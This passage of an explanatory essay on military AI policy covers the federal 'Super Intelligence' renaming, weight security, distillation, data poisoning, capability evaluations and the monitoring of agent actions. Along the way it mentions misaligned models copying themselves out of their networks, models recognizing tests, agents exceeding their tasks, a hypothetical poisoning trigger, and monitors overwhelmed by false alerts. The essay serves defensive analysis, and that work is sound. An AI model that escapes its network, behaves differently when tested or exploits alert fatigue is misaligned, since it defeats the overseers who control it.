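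On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. In federal documents the term now also covers a drone's target tracker, so an official who reads about the "risks of super intelligence" can't tell whether the phrase refers to AI in general or to AI far more capable than people.

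Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal work and whose members include the Pentagon's Emil Michael, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Several departments quickly renamed their chief AI officers. On November 13 the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, but said its programs would continue as before. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) notes that some experts call the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate.

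Under Marine Corps guidance, security and responsible-use requirements do not change with the office's new name, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). A report on AI risks that Trump has requested from his science advisers may be more useful than the renaming, though its value will depend on what they recommend and whether anyone acts on it.

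### Work that serves both aims

Some safety work is useful to armies even if they aren't worried about misalignment. The clearest case is protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A spy who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Developers can limit who has access to the weights and how much data can leave the computers that store them. Limiting outgoing data also makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. According to Lawfare, the 2026 defense act requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states.

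A model secure against Russian spies can still be misaligned, and it can do harm through the access its own users give it. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, by training a cheaper model on its answers, which is called distillation. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that Chinese companies do this and proposes that the Pentagon get new models before the public does. That might protect a military lead, but soldiers would be using models before ordinary customers had found their faults.

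Hostile states can also attack the training data. Suppose a Russian agent slips mislabeled images into the footage that Ukrainian companies share, so that an interceptor learns to ignore any Shahed drone with a white stripe. Engineers can look for such poisoning by recording each image's source and testing whether small marks change the model's answer. Similar tests may expose hidden behavior that nobody planted. These tests do not help when the data is clean but the training rewards the wrong thing, as in the game with the coin.

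When AISI or CAISI measures how well a model can hack, defenders learn what Russian or Iranian hackers could do with it and which flaws to fix first. The developer also learns how hard the model would be to contain. But the tests measure only ability, and a more capable model isn't necessarily more likely to try to break out of its network. The tests also carry risk, since both of the July incidents began in hacking evaluations.

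Reliability testing mainly reduces malfunctions, such as weapons missing their targets, that would weaken an army against Russia. It can also reveal misaligned behavior that is frequent and easy to see. The 2026 defense act requires a Pentagon framework for testing AI models, which must also set periods for validating them, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. The framework would not solve the problem of models that recognize tests.

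Monitoring can catch some of what testing misses, because it continues after the model is in use. Software checks each action an AI agent takes and, if something looks wrong, blocks the action or alerts a person. These checks don't always show whether a Russian hacker has hijacked the agent or the agent has exceeded its task, but someone can step in either way.

The difficulty is the number of alerts. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and the monitor catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. Staff would receive about 1,009 alerts a day, only nine of them for harmful actions, and the monitor would miss one harmful action a day. Staff in an office might manage that many alerts, but in a headquarters under missile attack they would probably start approving them without reading them.
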